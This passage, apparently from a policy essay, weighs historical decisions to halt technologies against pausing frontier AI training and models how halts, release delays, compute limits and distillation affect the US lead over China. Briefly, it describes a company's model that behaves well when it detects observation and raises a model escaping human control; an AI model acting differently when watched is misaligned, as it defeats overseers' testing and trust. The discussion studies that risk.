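| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Three failed test flights | Engineers, cosmonauts and officials | Go on | Ahead, but grounded |
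| Comet, 1954 | A crash nobody could explain | The public | Stop, resume, stop | Behind |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Noise, cost and possible ozone damage | The public | Stop | Ahead |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Easy for others to copy, hard to use | Officials and scientists, after public accidents | Stop | Racing in secret |

A rival's actual position explains little of what governments did. Officials' beliefs about the rival mattered more, as did what they thought they would lose by falling behind. The United States continued one program even though Germany was not racing, and stopped another while the Soviet Union was racing. Congress gave up the American airliner although two competitors had already flown.

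Doubt about a technology's value is the explanation that best fits which programs governments stopped. Nixon's advisers could not say when they would use biological weapons, and Congress was not convinced that airlines could fly a supersonic jet at a profit. In 1950, by contrast, the military chiefs wanted the hydrogen bomb. Scientists told Truman that the country already had a weapon good enough for retaliation, an argument that later persuaded Nixon to give up biological weapons. Truman rejected it just after the Soviets had broken the American nuclear monopoly. By the time Nixon accepted it 19 years later, the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons. Having a substitute seems to make it easier for governments to stop only if officials feel secure relying on it.

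Government advisers disagreed over the hydrogen bomb, the supersonic airliner and germ weapons, but disagreement alone did not stop a program. The cases differed in who could use the disagreement. Truman's advisers argued over the hydrogen bomb in secret, and those who lost could not appeal to anyone else. In 1971, the airliner's opponents had lost the argument inside the administration but had allies in Congress, which controlled the money and could read their objections in print.

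Secrecy therefore looks important, since officials kept the real debate from the public in all three cases where they continued. But governments keep secrets mainly about the technologies they value most, so a technology's perceived value may partly explain both the secrecy and the decision to continue. Nixon also reviewed germ weapons in private, although public anger had helped prompt the review.

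Visible harm halted Comet flights twice and Soyuz flights once, but the first Comet halt was too short to prevent another crash. The supersonic airliner and germ weapons programs ended without a disaster. The effect of cost is the hardest to judge. It helped end the supersonic airliner program, but the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by 1945, which gave officials a strong reason to want a result.

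These six cases cannot show how often governments press on, because they are few and were chosen for being famous and for ending differently. Even in a random sample of six, three decisions to press on would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. A longer list might include the biologists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions. No government forced them to resume, so they resemble the California company more closely than Truman's advisers do.

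### Where AI differs

In four of the six cases the state owned the project. Groves did not need a company's consent to keep Los Alamos running, and Nixon could close the germ programme with an order. De Havilland and Boeing were private, but De Havilland depended on a government certificate and Boeing on government money. Frontier developers have their own money, chips and staff, so Congress cannot end a training run by refusing to fund it. A president who wants the run to continue needs people he does not employ, and may not be able to seize the company legally. Because the knowledge is in private hands, a company can resist government pressure to resume work as well as pressure to stop. The California company's chief executive can stop the work, whereas Rotblat could only leave Los Alamos.

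AI models also have everyday civilian uses. The Atomic Energy Commission told Truman in its memorandum that the hydrogen bomb had no apparent peacetime use, so renouncing it would not have hurt the economy. Halting AI development would delay medicines, software and profits as well as weapons, which gives a government more reasons to object and the company more reasons to give in.

A rival's work on AI is also harder to observe. The commission believed that the United States would detect the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, and York's case for waiting depends on that. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes or missiles. If the American government halted AI development, it might get no signal as clear as an explosion that it was time to resume.

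The greatest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is that people might not get a chance to learn from a failure. Engineers raised the Comet's wreckage from the sea, found the crack and built a safer aircraft. The Soviet Union redesigned the Soyuz parachute system, and later versions still carry crews. If a model far more capable than people escaped human control, people might be unable to investigate what went wrong or build a safer version. Nuclear weapons carry a danger on that scale, but they do not act by themselves. Rendall and colleagues warn that the nuclear record can also mislead, because decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

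The Manhattan Project did face one warning of an irreversible disaster. In 1942 Edward Teller's first rough equations for a hydrogen bomb suggested that it might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. That summer physicists meeting under Oppenheimer at Berkeley did more realistic calculations and concluded that it would not, as Galison and Bernstein recount. The Berkeley group could settle the question on paper because they understood the physics well enough. The California company's engineers have no equations for predicting what their model will do outside a test. They have to learn from its behaviour, and the model behaves well when it detects that it is being observed.

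## Would a halt hand the lead to the rival?

Herbert York tried to estimate how much the United States would have lost by delaying the hydrogen bomb. A similar estimate for AI depends on how far behind China is and how fast it would move if American developers stopped. Officials tend to mention only the current gap. David Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

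### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put Chinese models three to nine months behind American ones. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American scores. In its data up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

Epoch dates models by their public release. American developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk therefore added two months to the American lead, but only as a personal estimate.

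Estimates of the gap also depend on which models researchers compare. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This comparison can overstate China's lag if its best models are closed.

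The gap also varies by task. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. But Chris McGuire said in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British government assessment placed it about six months behind in hacking ability.

Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. The Next Web (2026) cites a Stanford report that put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, based on Arena leaderboard scores of 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. The percentage means little because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point. The 39-point difference implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time, but it does not show how many months China would need to catch up.

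By late November the gap seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might reach nine months as the United States restricted access to chips and American companies made their models harder to copy.

Nearly all these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the backward-looking gap. A halt makes it more important to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two gaps are equal only if China can cover the remaining distance as quickly as the United States did, which is doubtful because China has had American models to learn from.

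### What China gains by following

ChinaTalk's analysis relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how abilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should put the United States about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, to roughly the gap that Epoch measured.

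Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. China's 6.5-month gain from distillation is worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Chinese companies collect American models' answers in bulk. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a report in which Anthropic accused five of them of harvesting more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The answers demonstrate skills that American developers taught their models through expensive reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

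A follower also saves money on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training of models it released. Much of the rest went on experiments to find out what works, and a competitor that already knows can skip many of them. It can also wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

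It is uncertain how much rivals gain by distilling American models. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress put the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one and the lead at about eight months, and said that stopping distillation could add about seven more. These figures differ from those ChinaTalk attributes to the institute. The seven-month figure came from an American industry estimate, and American AI companies are lobbying for laws against distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the lead could almost double without distillation, but he puts the current lead at three to six months.

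The experimental evidence is limited. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looked at small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, meaning they were trained on its outputs, and found that distillation cut the computing power needed severalfold on one test and more than a hundredfold on another. Anson Ho, who wrote the essay, guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage in computing power but doesn't eliminate it.

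Some people who train models are more sceptical about how much distillation helps. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and the large gains come later, when the model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* found that the copying Anthropic described had a "very mixed" effect. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's improvement came from distillation at all.

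### A halt of three months and a halt of twelve

These estimates allow a rough calculation of how a halt would affect the American lead. Suppose every American developer stops training at the same time with a lead of 6.5 months, nobody steals a model, and the ratio of American to Chinese computing power stays the same. Chinese researchers working entirely on their own would be 13 months behind, but they would continue at the pace the Americans kept before the halt.

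What happens next depends on how much China needs new American models:

- If it doesn't need them, it continues at full speed.
- If copying always closes half the distance between China's own research and the newest American model, China moves at half speed. Each month its own research advances by a month, but there is half a month less to gain from copying.
- If copying gives China nothing further from models it already has, it stalls for 6.5 months, until its own research reaches the level it has copied. It then continues at full speed.

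The table shows the American lead in months at the end of each halt. The last two columns are for developers that keep training but release nothing new, and compare Chinese models with the unreleased American ones.

| Chinese progress without new American models | No training for 3 months | No training for 12 months | No releases for 3 months | No releases for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 3.5 | China leads by 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
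| Half speed | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Stalls, then full speed | 6.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 13 |

The United States would still be ahead after three months without training, even if China did not slow down. After a year without training, it would have almost no lead in the two favourable cases and would be well behind in the third.

During a halt, China would draw level after 6.5 months plus the number of months that drafting is worth. If drafting is worth another 6.5 months, as the institute's estimate implies, China would need 13 months to catch up. If the sceptics are right and drafting is worth only two, China would need 8.5 months, and a year's halt would leave it 3.5 months ahead. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. The dispute about distillation therefore matters a great deal for a year's halt, since it determines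 whether China would catch up in that time, but hardly at all for a three-month halt, which is too short for China to catch up on either estimate.

The ratio of computing power would probably not stay the same either. American companies would still own most of the chips when the halt ended, and could keep installing more during it. They might regain some of the lead they had lost, which the table does not include.

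### Holding back a release

Delaying releases would lengthen the true American lead under two of the three assumptions and would not shorten it under the third. ChinaTalk reaches the same conclusion. If American developers hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from.

But after a year without new American releases, a Chinese company at half speed would be only two weeks behind the best American model available to the public, and some customers might switch. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue, but not all of that revenue would go to Chinese competitors.

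A delayed release is the kind of halt that costs least against China, but it also does least about loss of control.

### Limiting chips or automated research

A government could also let training continue but limit the computing power developers use for it. If American developers gave up half of theirs, their advantage would fall from 16:1 to 8:1, and the lead from computing power alone would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If copying still cut that lead in half, the actual lead would settle at about 4.9 months instead of 6.5. Giving up three-quarters would leave a lead of about 3.25 months.

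These figures rest on a rough historical relationship, and the institute's August report implies that each doubling is worth closer to 4.5 months. But a limit of this kind has an advantage over a complete stop, because the loss of lead levels off instead of growing every month. ChinaTalk judges that material restrictions would lose the United States a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it.

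The effect of limiting automated AI research on the US lead is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI expects companies with more chips to be able to run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of computing power stays the same. With a limit, the United States would therefore give up some of the lead it might otherwise gain. The Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and having developers that cross them move chips and staff to safety work or new applications. It argues that AI could still improve much faster under such a policy than it does today.

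### When a few months matter more

The table weights every month equally, which may soon be wrong. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post", and automated research is the best reason to think so.

Suppose a developer's progress triples in speed once its models can do most of its research, and that American developers have reached that point while Chinese ones are 6.5 months away. If the Americans continue, they make as much progress as 19.5 months at the old pace would bring before the Chinese reach the same point. If China does not slow down, a three-month American pause cuts that lead to 10.5 months' worth of progress. If the Americans pause for a year, the Chinese reach that point 5.5 months before the Americans restart and make 16.5 months' worth of progress in that time.

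The example leaves out China's copying of American models, from which it could learn more as they improved. But it shows that a three-month halt could shrink the American lead by nine months, just when officials most want to keep it. The United States would still be ahead, but whether the remaining lead is enough depends on whether a decisive strategic advantage exists.

### Stolen models and rented chips

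All of this assumes that China has to learn from American models without access to their weights. A spy who copied the weights of the best American model could close the gap in a day. If that happened at the start of a halt, Chinese researchers could spend the next three months building on a model as good as any in America. But continuing to train would be a poor defence, because spies could steal the next model too.

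Access to chips also weakens the slowing effect that an American halt would have on China, but more gradually. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If China found many more such chips during a halt, it could speed up instead of slowing down.

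The same dependence gives Washington a way to offset the time lost to a halt. If China lost both its rented and its smuggled chips, it would have a little over half its present supply. Each doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds 3.25 months to the lead it provides, so that lead would grow from 13 months to almost 16. The gain would take time to appear, but it would nearly equal the length of a three-month halt.

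Washington has begun to do this with a Commerce Department rule, in effect since 19 November, covering overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the next model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, expected in November, may not appear until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Both companies have reason to blame American rules for their delays. Larger companies such as Alibaba have stockpiles to draw on, according to Mint.

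Stopping distillation is a more complicated remedy. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the defences last, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. But Chinese developers who can no longer copy American models will not slow down when American developers stop making them. A three-month halt would then shorten the lead by the full three months, though the lead would be longer to begin with.

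A long halt might also change how Chinese companies work. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying would at best narrow the gap with rivals and would make it hard to overtake them. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng made a similar point in 2024. If American developers stopped for a year, more Chinese companies would have to work without copying. Some might fail, since imitation had given them a target and spared them costly mistakes, but any that succeeded would no longer need another company to imitate.

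### If the halt lasts longer than planned

Officials may accept the figures for a three-month halt and still expect it to last longer. Anthropic's delay, for example, has no fixed end. If engineers have not explained a warning sign after three months, they have the same reason to wait as they had at the start.

If a national halt planned for three months lasted nine, China would end up 2.5 months ahead if it kept working at full speed, or two months behind at half speed. A government could limit this risk by agreeing in advance to review the halt on fixed dates, or if a Chinese model came within a certain distance of the best American one. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help with the scheduled reviews. Tracking China's progress would be more difficult because, although its public models are easy to test, the government would also need intelligence about unreleased ones.

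### When only one company stops

So far every American developer has stopped. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped alone, and the California company proposes to do the same.

If the best American developer pauses for two months while another is one month behind, the other catches up after one month and takes the lead, so the country loses one month of progress. A year-long pause would also lose the country only one month, provided the other developer kept its usual pace. A company that stops alone therefore cannot set the country back by more than its lead over the next American developer, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months.

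China would not slow down much in this case, because it could learn from the remaining American models. But a loss of one month is small enough to tolerate even if China keeps its pace. Most of the harm would fall on the company itself, which would lose customers, staff and investors to its domestic rivals.

America's chips are spread over several companies, so this kind of halt would do even less damage to its lead. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written before 2026, estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI between 5 and 10 per cent, while DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent. It also warned that China could catch up by concentrating its chips in a single project. In that case, halting the leading American company would matter more, but other American companies would still have far more chips than any Chinese developer has today.

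### Which halts does the fear count against?

The fear of losing the lead is a serious objection to a national training halt that lasts most of a year or has no planned end. Even on the most favourable assumptions, a twelve-month halt would leave the United States about one month ahead. Officials who expect AI to soon speed up its own development have good reason to refuse such a halt unless China stops as well.

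The risk of losing the lead is a much weaker objection to a three-month national halt, which would use up between none and just under half of a 6.5-month lead. In the California case, the two-month pause seemed likely to use up most of the lead because the officials believed China was only three months behind. Current estimates suggest the lead is about twice that long, and only one company would be pausing, so the pause would probably shorten the country's lead by only a few weeks.

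The fear of losing the lead to a rival is barely a reason to oppose delaying a release, except as a worry about sales, and it is even less of a reason to oppose rules that let training continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety measures campaigners are actually asking for would affect the race by perhaps one or two per cent. An official who cites China to oppose a testing requirement is using an argument suited to a much larger measure, such as a year-long national shutdown.
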